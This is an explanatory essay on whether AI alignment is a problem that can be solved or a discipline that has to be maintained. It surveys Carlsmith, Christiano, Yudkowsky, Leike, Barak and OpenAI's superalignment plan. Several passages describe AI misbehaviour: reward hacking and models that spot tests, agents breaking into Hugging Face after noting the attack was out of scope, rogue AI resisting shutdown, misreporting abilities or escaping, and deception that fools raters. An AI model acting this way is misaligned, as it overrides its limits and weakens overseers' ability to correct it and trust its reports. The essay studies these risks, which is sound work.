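# Is AI alignment a problem to solve or a discipline to maintain?

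## What would it mean for alignment to be solved?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and above all of keeping them from seeking power that nobody meant them to have. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that people should be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The survey *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2023) distinguishes alignment from capability because alignment has more to do with a system's objectives than with its skill. A model's skill at long division, for example, doesn't determine how well aligned it is.

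Some researchers hold the solution view, that alignment, or at least the most important part of it, can one day be completed. Others hold the maintenance view, that alignment needs continuing work for as long as AI systems and their surroundings change. Much of the disagreement arises because writers use "solved" to describe very different outcomes.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

Developers train a language model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They build a neural network, a large web of simple computing nodes joined by connections of adjustable strength, and a training algorithm sets those strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the process into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples. A language model predicts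 how each text continues, and the algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Post-training shapes a model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on human preferences or, for mathematics and code, on whether an answer passes a check. They alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, then add other software around the model, such as filters that block harmful requests. Anthropic's account of its model Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, is typical. After pre-training, Anthropic post-trained and fine-tuned the model towards the values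 in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Paid workers helped by choosing between outputs and by attacking the model to find its weaknesses.

No one writes a goal into the model directly at any point in this sequence. Developers reward behaviour, and they cannot fully predict what else the model will learn. One common failure is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a training or test measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward. In an experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right but did not make the answers more accurate. A different failure, goal misgeneralization, occurs when a model learns the wrong lesson from sound training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the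 agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Ji and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can happen even if the reward is perfectly specified.

Failures also occur outside such experiments. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the independent evaluator METR called this a misalignment incident. Großmann quotes from METR's investigation, in which one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The most extreme failure would be loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

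Alignment failures can also be hard to detect. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), reward hacking has become a leading concern among people who design safety tests, and models can often detect when they are being tested, so test results deserve less trust. This makes any claim to have solved alignment harder to support, because a misaligned model might pass every test and a developer with an aligned model might be unable to prove it.

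### Two kinds of work

Mathematicians tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and nobody has needed to prove the theorem again. Computer security is never finished in this way. A company that repairs every known flaw in its software still needs its security staff, because attackers look for new flaws and programmers write new code. Public health also takes continuing work, and a city with clean water keeps testing it.

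Both views appear in writing about alignment. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, as wanting development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". He reads this as a belief that alignment can be solved once and for all. The quotation does not quite commit the institute to that, since it could want a halt until there is a good method and still expect to work on alignment every year after development resumes. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares alignment with marriage, child-rearing, diplomacy and economic policy. In each of these, the parties and their circumstances change, so people keep adjusting without expecting a final solution.

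A commenter on the post suggested that an automated system generally competent at managing and renegotiating such relationships would itself be the solution. A house with a good thermostat still needs heating, but the people living there no longer have to think about the temperature. By this standard, alignment could count as solved while the work of alignment continued, as long as people no longer had to do it.

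Some of the confusion comes from the word "alignment" rather than "solved". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes the problem as unsolved, meaning that leading AI companies have yet to find a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the goals and take the actions their developers intend. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies a looser usage, in which an AI system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks users give it. Alignment in that sense overlaps with ordinary product improvement, and "solved" could hardly mean more than "reliable enough".

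### Carlsmith's definition

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a solution in terms of two goals, Safety and Benefits.

Safety, in his restricted sense, means avoiding loss of control. An AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. It might resist shutdown, misreport its abilities, tamper with its training or escape from the computers it runs on. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are left powerless or dead. The AIs would not need to coordinate, because many systems with different aims could go rogue separately, even fight one another, and still collectively hold all the power.

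This leaves out much that could go wrong. If people hand power to AI systems without being manipulated or coerced into it, Safety has not failed, however bad the result. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and it obeys, the AI has not gone rogue, because someone intended that result.

Benefits means access to the main good things that superintelligence could do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. Access is enough, so if people could use such an AI to cure cancer but chose not to, they would still have achieved Benefits. Other ways of getting roughly the same good things also count, such as narrower AI systems, AI that runs fast but is only somewhat better than a human, or high-fidelity emulations of human brains.

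The core of the problem, for Carlsmith, is that going after Benefits can cost Safety. Anyone who fails on Safety has failed on alignment. There are several ways not to fail:

- Avoiding the problem means not building superintelligent agents at all. Carlsmith placed the world of early 2025 here, "though perhaps, not for much longer".
- Handling the problem means building such agents and keeping Safety, without becoming able to use their main abilities safely. A developer might trust them only with mathematics research, say, or only inside very restrictive environments.
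- Solving the problem takes Safety and Benefits together, plus the creation of superintelligent agents and the ability to elicit their main useful capabilities safely. To "elicit" a capability is to get the performance the AI would give if it were trying its best to do the task in the desired way.

Solving the problem is therefore not the only good outcome. People who avoid or handle it may still reach Benefits by another route, and Carlsmith calls any combination of Safety and Benefits "victory". He calls Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure" and would accept it if necessary. His definition of solving the problem also leaves open how much of the safety comes from an AI's motives and how much from limits on what it can do, so an AI with imperfect values might meet it.

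None of these conditions covers what happens after somebody meets them. They require only that loss of control has not happened yet and that at least one actor can safely use at least one AI that barely qualifies as superintelligent. Carlsmith concedes that it sounds strange to say somebody solved the problem but later failed on it, but his definition permits this, and he describes how it could happen. A rogue AI might already be at large when somebody finds the solution. The developer with the solution might have too little power compared with more reckless developers. Or its method might be too burdensome to keep using while the race continues.

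He sets the bar there because what he most wants from a safe superintelligence is help with the transition to a world of advanced AI: designing the next generation of systems safely (or finding out that nobody can), dealing with reckless developers, improving governance, and making wise decisions about what to do next. In a footnote he adds that "help" probably means the AIs do effectively all the work. Alignment work therefore continues after the problem is solved, much as the commenter with the automated manager proposed. The outcome then depends on whether the first safe superintelligences, given the options they have, choose to keep their successors safe and useful as well. The human share of the work could fall steeply if they do, but otherwise alignment might not stay solved for very long.

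### The standards he sets aside

Carlsmith names five alternative standards and declines to build any of them into his definition.

Safety at all scales would mean that people could safely build even the most capable AI that is physically possible. A maximal superintelligence may be enormously more capable than a minimal one, and he thinks humans fairly clearly should not try to plan for that whole range now, or assume that the same techniques will work throughout it. A minimal superintelligence would be a better planner. It might report that it can find no safe way to go further, but in that case, he argues, unaided humans would not have found one either. This argument holds only if the AI is trying its hardest and reporting honestly, which safe elicitation should ensure. If people were wrong to think they had solved the problem for a minimal superintelligence, they could not rely on its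 advice about going further.

Fully competitive safety means that a careful developer could keep pace with extremely incautious ones all the way to maximal superintelligence. This requires a very low "alignment tax", the researchers' term for the time and resources it takes to make an AI safe, because a developer who spends them may fall behind one who does not. Carlsmith settles for "adequately competitive safety", which requires only a tax low enough to prevent any loss of control, given the competitors who actually exist. He also observes that nearly all developers have their own reasons to avoid losing control, so better information or shared techniques might slow the reckless ones down.

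Permanent safety means being secure forever against loss of control, and it is probably what many people understand by "solved". The world could get there by learning to build ever more capable AI safely, or by not building more capable AI at all. Carlsmith resists permanent safety as a goal because it strikes him as trying to control the future too much, or to "grip too hard", and he warns that pursuing it brings its own risks. It may also still require ongoing work, since a world that stays safe by not building more powerful systems has to keep enforcing that restriction.

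Near-term safety is a much weaker standard. It requires only avoiding loss of control for, say, the first few decades after the first superintelligences appear. Solving the problem in Carlsmith's sense does not guarantee even this. He leaves near-term safety out of his definition partly to focus on the technical question, and partly because some ways of stabilising the world, such as large amounts of top-down control, are frightening in themselves.

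Complete alignment requires superintelligent AI to fully share the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. The classic argument that this is necessary starts from the premise that nobody can contain a superintelligence, whether by outside barriers or by inner rules such as "don't lie". According to this argument, the AI would then pursue its long-term goals to the extreme and resist correction. Because human values are fragile, even slightly wrong goals would lead to a future with nothing of value.

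Carlsmith takes none of these steps for granted. He expects limits on an AI's options to help, and probably rule-like motives too. He does not want to give up the ability to correct the AI or shut it down, and he finds the extreme version of value fragility counterintuitive. The disagreement is more than verbal. If the classic argument is right, a world that meets Carlsmith's definition is unstable, because an AI with nearly right values would not stay safe for long. He grants that people who accept the argument mostly recommend a more modest first target than complete alignment, such as an AI that does limited tasks and allows correction.

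### A cheap method for any AI and any goal

*Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI*, a forum post from 2022 or earlier, uses a far more demanding definition, under which solving alignment means having a cheap and easily scalable method for aligning AI of any capability level to any goal. "Any capability level" amounts to safety at all scales, and "cheap" comes close to fully competitive safety. "Any goal" goes beyond everything on Carlsmith's list, and it is an odd thing to want, since the method would work equally well for a tyrant and a hospital.

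The post argues that even a superintelligence might never get this far. In it, an AI that wants to make paperclips needs a faster successor with the same goal. Copying itself helps, but the new hardware needs a different network structure, and the AI understands its own tangled workings only roughly, so it cannot be sure that the successor will still want paperclips. Then it discovers 1,193 copies of a rival AI that modify themselves with little care for whether their goals survive. Checking the successor properly would take two days, but the paperclip AI will fall irreversibly behind in two hours, so it cuts the check short.

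Suppose that a reasonable effort has a 99% chance of preserving an AI's goals at each succession. The chance that they survive *n* successions is then 0.99 to the power *n*, which drops to one half after about 69 successions and below 1% after 500. To have a 90% chance of preserving its goals through 1,000 successions, the AI would need to reduce the failure rate to roughly one in 10,000 per succession. This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nobody detects and repairs them. If repair is possible, the goals are much more likely to survive, but somebody has to keep monitoring for failures.

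One commenter argued that if messy models are too hard to align, developers shouldn't build them. There are many possible designs and many ways to make things go well, and the commenter would find it surprising if all of them were too hard. A reply in the thread countered that messiness comes in degrees. A developer who insists on readable designs needs extra resources, and these might remain more than zero percent of total resources for a very long time.

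That seems plausible, and it would be enough to show that alignment isn't "cheap", but not that it is unsafe. If every developer spent a twentieth of its resources on alignment forever, and nobody ever lost control of a superintelligence, Carlsmith's definition could count alignment as solved, while the post's definition would count it as unsolved.

### Alignment as a process

Some researchers define alignment in a way that leaves little room for it ever to be finished. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers found in a literature search up to November 2023. A single reader sorted passages from the papers by theme and read 85 of them in full. The review defines value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents. People identify the relevant values, express them in a form that a system can act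 on, and then calibrate the system by evaluating it, giving feedback and adjusting it. Since stakeholders and contexts change while a system is in use, good behaviour in the first version is "no guarantee of future alignment". McKinlay and colleagues therefore recommend regular checks throughout a system's life, but don't specify how often.

*Beyond Static Models* (2026) expresses a similar idea as a quantity for training to minimise. In simplified notation it is:

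$$P_t(\theta) + \lambda D_t(\theta) - \gamma M_t$$

The first term, P, measures how badly a model with weights θ fits people's preferences at time *t*. The term D keeps the model close to earlier versions that developers had already aligned, and M is an optional memory of past preferences. The constants λ and γ set how much D and M count. Because the formula uses preferences at a particular time, the best weights change when preferences do, and the formula specifies no final *t*.

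Others hold the same position for different reasons. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) treats alignment as a matter of governance, which people must manage, imperfectly, for as long as a system operates. Großmann regards AI safety as an ongoing challenge but accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Kaarel Hänni holds, in *alignment is infinite*, that the relevant questions never run out.

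The review by McKinlay and colleagues is good evidence of how computer scientists use the term, but weaker evidence of what future AI will require, since, as they complain, the field has relied mostly on theory and simulation. The argument from changing values also fits some parts of alignment better than others. Ideas of acceptable speech shift from decade to decade, but people will probably always want an AI not to copy itself to a stranger's server and refuse to shut down. Quite possibly, people will still be recalibrating AI systems to changing values long after they have a settled answer to rogue behaviour.

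### When could the work stop?

Whether alignment is a problem to solve or a discipline to maintain depends on how "solved" is defined. The definition also determines what "research effort needed" means, because a task with an end has a total (a stock) while a task without one has only a yearly level (a flow). In the table, "research" means finding new methods. Developers would still have to apply known methods to each new system, whichever definition they had met.

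| Definition | What would have to be true | Could alignment research stop? |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable training method (*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*) | Developers have a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the intended goals | Only if the method also works for every later model |
| Solving the problem (Carlsmith) | No loss of control so far; superintelligent agents exist; somebody can safely use their main abilities and has access to the main benefits | No, though AI systems might do nearly all of it |
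| Near-term safety | No loss of control in roughly the first few decades of superintelligence | No, because the danger may return afterwards |
| Safety at all scales | People are in a position to build the most capable possible AI safely | Largely, but reckless developers could still cause a catastrophe |
| Fully competitive safety | The same, at so low a cost that careful developers keep pace with reckless ones | Yes |
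| Permanent safety | The world is secure from loss of control for ever | Yes, but if the security rests on a halt to more capable AI, enforcement must continue |
| Complete alignment | Superintelligent AI fully shares the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection | For humans, probably; the AI would still have to preserve those values in its successors |
| A universal method (*Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI*) | A cheap, scalable method aligns AI of any capability to any goal | Yes |
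| An ongoing process (McKinlay and colleagues) | People keep identifying values, putting them into practice and recalibrating | No, not while the systems are in use |

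## Why do some researchers expect alignment to be finished?

A few researchers think alignment is already mostly solved. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has worked at the AI safety groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026). He expects current methods to be enough. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment.

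Most people who hold the solution view think the end is further off, and they hope to reach it by one of two routes. The direct route is to find a method that aligns AI of any capability. The indirect route is to build AI systems that people can trust to do alignment research, and have them work out the rest.

### A method that keeps working

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, has spent about a decade looking for a scalable alignment technique, by which he means one that works just as well when the underlying learning algorithm becomes much more powerful. A fixed reward written by hand fails this test because it only approximates what people want, and a stronger learner will find more opportunities for reward hacking. Christiano argues that without a scalable technique, developers must keep investing in alignment research just to keep up with improvements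 in AI. So he regards something like the maintenance view as the fallback if the search for a scalable technique fails.

He also wants the technique's share of a developer's total spending on an AI system to shrink towards zero as that total grows. A technique whose cost grows with the square root of total spending would meet this requirement, because a developer who spends 100 times as much overall would spend only 10 times as much on alignment. A technique that always takes 5% of the budget would fail it.

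In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano explains how he looks for such a technique. He assumes the worst about facts nobody knows yet, such as what large neural networks learn. He proposes an algorithm and tries to think of any plausible story in which it leads to "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he repairs or abandons the algorithm and starts again.

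For example, a developer might train an AI to predict what a set of cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans that would earn high ratings. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, it could find a plan that gathers influence in ways they would never notice, then uses that influence to make the cameras show false scenes that the raters would like. Christiano doesn't know whether this would happen in practice, but he can't rule it out, so he counts the algorithm as a failure. Giving the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed doesn't solve the problem, because the AI may know things about events off camera that no assistant can discover by breaking the question into smaller ones.

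In 2021 Paul Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment algorithm with no plausible story of how it would fail. He was optimistic partly because researchers in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. He acknowledged that worst-case alignment might be as hard as P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

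Finding the algorithm would end the search for a method, but testing and a large engineering job would follow. Christiano expects the case for safety to rest on convincing arguments that people have tried and failed to break for some years, not on a literal proof. He also expects the applied work to exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude, even if the algorithm is very good.

Christiano returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center, which hopes to explain mechanically why neural networks behave as they do and to use the explanations in training. He gave the centre about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. This estimate isn't directly comparable with his 2021 figure, which had no deadline. He also guessed that existing alignment methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI reaches that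 level. On these estimates, a scalable method is mainly a backup plan, valuable because there may be no other way forward if existing methods fail.

### The textbook from the future

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is among the best-known pessimists about AI, but he does think alignment has a solution. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he imagines that a textbook from a hundred years in the future falls into people's hands, with all the simple ideas that really work. They could then probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.)

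Yudkowsky compares alignment to an episode in the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used a function called the sigmoid to set how strongly each node responds to its input. Sigmoids are complicated and carry training signals badly through many layers. Researchers eventually replaced them with a simpler function, the ReLU, or max(x, 0), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The ReLU works far better, and anyone could have written it down decades earlier. Yudkowsky thinks people will likewise attempt alignment with complicated methods that work worse than simple ones they haven't yet found.

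His standard for success is low. He would accept a powerful AI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". So his pessimism doesn't come from demanding perfect values or certainty.

Some researchers expect alignment to be finished because they think it has to succeed on the first attempt with a sufficiently capable AI. Scientists usually learn by failing, and developers can do this with weak AI systems, but these researchers think a misaligned AI above some level of ability would kill everyone. Yudkowsky expects practice on weaker systems to help less than it might, because many of the worst problems would appear only in stronger ones. For example, an AI has to be quite capable before it can deceive its developers by deliberately behaving well.

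Yudkowsky thinks keeping AI too weak to be dangerous wouldn't help for long, because he expects that within two years of the first actor being able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. He concludes that a careful developer would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", a very large action that stops everyone else from building an unaligned AI. Any AI strong enough to do this, he argues, would also be strong enough to be dangerous. He thinks people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

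Even with the textbook, people would still have something to maintain. Yudkowsky compares a powerful AI at work to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only while people actively maintain certain features of its design.

In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that people must succeed on the first critical try, but he argues that they can learn a lot before it by studying small models of alignment failures, including AI that pretends to be aligned. He adds that developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises, so they needn't make one leap from safe systems to dangerous ones. He also sees no need for a single pivotal act, because aligned AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as by advancing alignment research. He worries more that developers can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing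 forces them to solve it in time.

Garriga-Alonso goes further and says "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He expects no single model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models are expensive, improve slowly during training and have arrived in a smooth progression.

The record so far fits both views. Developers have survived every failure, including the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because they could still notice what the systems had done and retrain them. Yudkowsky also expects failures of that kind to be survivable. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are very superhuman, and nobody has yet tested an alignment method on such models.

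### OpenAI's four-year plan

AI systems could work out the alignment methods that researchers still lack. OpenAI publicly adopted this plan on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a new team to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team, which would get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then.

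OpenAI's team planned to align superintelligence by building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and running it on vast amounts of computing power. The AI would then align more capable systems step by step. OpenAI set both a date and a test for success, which few statements of the solution view include. To pass the test, a solution had to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved.

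Leike gave a more detailed schedule that year in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Filan. By mid-2025 the team should know which techniques could align the automated researcher. By mid-2026 the researcher should be mostly done, leaving a year for it to help align superintelligence. If AI progress was too slow to produce a capable enough model, the project would run late, but the danger would also be further off.

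He wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. If people do only one task in a hundred, and that task takes as long as before, the same team can produce up to 100 times as much research, or up to 1,000 times as much if they do only one in a thousand. The last few tasks matter a great deal, because a team that automates 90% of its work gets at most a tenfold gain, however fast its AI systems are.

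The plan lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, which disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never got close to the promised computing power and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. One of them said OpenAI had never told the team whether the pledge meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it at the end. OpenAI had promised a fixed amount of computing power for a project that was meant to end, but funded it from a budget that the company revised every quarter.

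OpenAI described the change differently, telling Axios that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Kahn reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote that the company had to keep improving its safety work as each new model raised the stakes. They put more weight on testing the models then in development than on theories about later models. Their position is close to the maintenance view.

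The episode shows how hard it is to protect a long project inside a company that sells products. It's weak evidence about whether alignment can be finished, because OpenAI never carried out the plan it had announced.

OpenAI has since set a broader target and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

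OpenAI's 2023 plan was to build an AI system that researches alignment, but it now plans to build one that does AI research more generally and could also work on alignment. The same system would therefore speed up the creation of the more powerful models that need aligning. OpenAI hopes the system will help solve alignment, but concedes that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

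### Leike's case for delegation

Leike moved to Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Science team, and in January 2026 he restated the case for delegation in *Alignment is not solved*.

1. Aligning superintelligence may be extremely difficult, but people don't have to do it themselves.
2. They need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.
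3. They can check whether they have succeeded, because a human-level researcher would produce work they can read and understand, in their own field.
4. If humans could work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could as well.
5. Such a researcher is close, and developers will reach it through many small improvements, so they can adapt their safeguards along the way.

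Leike has evidence for the last of these from his own workplace, Anthropic. Over 2025 the company's model Claude took over almost all the writing of research code, much of the running of standard experiments and most of the reading of transcripts. It also passed the brainstorming interview that the alignment team gives to job candidates. In an informal poll, the company's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Leike also reports that recent models behave much better in Anthropic's tests than those of early 2025, which makes him more willing to trust the next ones.

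The argument depends heavily on the condition in its fourth step. Yudkowsky's textbook would satisfy that condition, since he thinks human science could find the answer in a century with unlimited retries. Leike told Filan that automated researchers might do thousands of years of work in a week. That could provide a century's worth of research, but not unlimited retries. If finding the answer requires watching a real superintelligence fail, faster thinking doesn't help much, and automated researchers would still have to succeed on the first critical try, like everyone else.

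Yudkowsky also objects that no AI could be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to solve alignment. Filan similarly asked Leike what would be left for an AI to solve by the time developers could trust it, since a good alignment researcher has to be creative, plan ahead and think very well about how AI systems misbehave. Leike replied that the AI could do small, well-defined tasks with no long-term goals of its own, and people would then piece the results together. Developers could also measure whether a model had become good at dangerous things, such as copying itself out of the company's computers, before it became good at research.

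This seems a reasonable answer for an assistant. As Filan pointed out, it fits less well with the goal of automating 99.9% of the work, because deciding which small tasks are worth doing is a large part of research.

### Judging the work

Leike describes the most serious obstacle in his own post. He says alignment research is a "hard fuzzy task", meaning that it is difficult and nobody has a reliable way to score the results. His team spent much of 2025 trying to help people supervise AI in such tasks, but made little progress and isn't sure why.

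His answer is that researchers can already score many pieces of it. One example is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The score is the share of the performance gap that the training recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained model} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model's ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the strong model could reach 80% with perfect labels, and training on the supervisor's labels brings it to 75%. The method has then recovered three quarters of the gap. An automated researcher could try thousands of methods and keep those with the best scores. For tasks that need judgement, Leike suggests training models on examples of good research taste, or having them try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. If none of this works, automating the engineering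 would still free people to do more of the judging, which he says takes up only a small fraction of their time.

But a score like this depends on questions with known answers, and nobody knows whether a method will still work on a superintelligence. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes empirical alignment research, where experiments help people judge the results, from conceptual research, where people mostly have to think about an argument and decide whether it convinces them. He does expect automated empirical work to help a lot with conceptual research. OpenAI's figures also suggest that people still supply the judgement. In 2026, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, and in the most recent six months, over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

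Much therefore depends on whether people can judge research they couldn't have produced. Christiano thinks that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field, and Leike agrees. Leike described to Filan an experiment that tests how well AI can help with the checking. Researchers take a good piece of work and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They train a model to tell the two versions apart and measure how often it succeeds, then measure how often it mentions the flaw when they ask it for a critique. If it can detect many flaws that it doesn't mention, people shouldn't rely on it to check work.

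Filan wasn't fully reassured, because training might produce critiques that only sound good, and reviewers who rely on them could train the next model to sound even better. Leike called this a valid concern and proposed deliberately training deceptive models to see whether the checks catch them.

### Errors that every copy shares

A commenter on Leike's post objects that automated research would lose one of the main protections of human science. Scientists often make mistakes, but different groups make different ones and criticise one another. If one model, or several closely related ones, did most alignment research, its errors of judgement would appear throughout that research, with no independent group to catch them. The commenter adds that people couldn't check this judgement as a few separate tasks, because a model makes dozens of small choices when it writes a program, such as what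 to plot and which patterns to mention.

Having models replicate important results many times, as Leike suggests, catches fewer errors if the models share blind spots. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw 10% of the time. If three reviewers err independently, all of them miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if the reviewers are copies of one model, and 2% of these flaws fall into a blind spot they all share, about 2% will get past every copy, whether there are ten or a thousand.

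Developers could use models from different companies and keep some human groups working without AI advice. Both would help, but many companies train on much the same text with similar methods, so their models probably share some blind spots too. Even if AI can do a large part of the research, the objection undermines the idea that people can gain as much confidence as they like by running more copies.

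### Barak's two objections

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak expects and wants AI to do a growing share of safety research. But in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he denies that an "AI scientist" will solve the problem. He criticises the plan to build an AI that is expert at AI research, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy safe AGI.

He objects that there will be no gap between these steps, because AI abilities are uneven, many companies compete, and industries adopt AI at different speeds. By the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, people will already be using powerful AI agents widely, including where they could do enormous harm. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday, and agents had already broken into another company's systems, while the automated researcher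 was still a goal for 2028.

Leike also expects a continuous transition, but he thinks this is good news because developers can improve their safeguards with each model. Whether he is right depends on how fast alignment research advances relative to capabilities research. He argued in 2023 that automation would favour alignment because the alignment community is so much smaller than the capabilities community. This holds if both get the same number of AI workers. Adding 10,000 AI researchers would make a field of 100 people 101 times as large, but a field of 1,000 only 11 times as large. If automation instead makes every existing researcher ten times as productive, the ratio between the two fields' output stays the same. A company that hopes to profit from better models may well give most of the new AI workers to the larger field.

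Barak also objects that there is no brilliant insight for an AI scientist to find. He thinks safety will need several imperfect layers of defence, and that people must build much of the machinery beforehand. A discovery about software flaws is of little use to a company that can't send secure updates to its customers. Adoption is also slow. In 1996, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Attackers could exploit them in practice by 2004, yet many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

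This is more a forecast than an argument, and the ReLU is a small counterexample, since a simple idea replaced a worse one across a whole field. But even a brilliant insight would have to pass through the slow process that Barak describes, which would take time after the research had ended.

### Who does the work afterwards?

Even if delegation succeeded completely, alignment work might never end. Leike told Filan that a human-level automated researcher would probably work out how to align the next version of itself before starting on superintelligence. That next version would be better placed to align the one after it. Asked whether people would still have jobs, Leike said he would be happy for AI to replace him, but expected people to do the last 1% or 0.1% of the work. He also thought some people should always stay in the loop, even if they could follow only the broad outline of what the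 AI systems were doing.

Human effort might then fall steeply while the total amount of alignment work rose. If the automated researchers find a method that scales, the research can stop, because the indirect route has led to the direct one. If they don't, each new generation of AI will need fresh research, and developers will spend computing power on it instead of salaries. Barak recommends planning for continued research. He wants developers to spend a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of their computing power on safety at all times, rather than have AI work on safety for a period before it does anything else. This effort would be ongoing, and Christiano's condition on cost would rule it out because the fraction doesn't shrink.

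### What could make a solution last?

Even if the first automated researchers are trustworthy, alignment stays solved only if each generation of AI makes the next one trustworthy too. To achieve this, Christiano's approach relies on corrigibility, which roughly means being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a reply to Christiano, explains that his approach needs corrigibility to survive amplification, the step in which copies of a model work together to make better judgements than one copy could.

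The attraction of corrigibility is that small flaws might shrink. An AI with slightly wrong values has some reason to protect them. An AI that mostly wants people to stay in control has a reason to tell them about its remaining flaws and to help keep those out of its successor. A toy model shows how much this matters. Let $e_n$ be the size of the flaw in generation *n*. Each handover adds a new flaw of size *d*, and *r* is the factor by which the inherited flaw shrinks or grows:

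$$e_{n+1} = r\,e_n + d$$

If every generation halves the flaw it inherits, so that *r* is 0.5, a flaw that starts at zero never grows larger than 2*d*. If every generation makes the inherited flaw 10% worse, it passes 1,000*d* within 50 generations. Nobody knows *r* for real AI systems, and it may change as they become more capable. Filan's worry also applies here, because AI systems might remove only the flaws that their checkers can detect. Even when the flaw stays small, it does so because each generation repairs part of it.

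*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to run institutions that competently pursue them, for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Human institutions drift from their original values because their founders die and later members reinterpret the rules. Digital minds needn't age, and an institution could store exact copies of them to consult or restore when it was unclear what the founders wanted. The institution would also need enough power to defend itself, which the paper argues it could have if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up.

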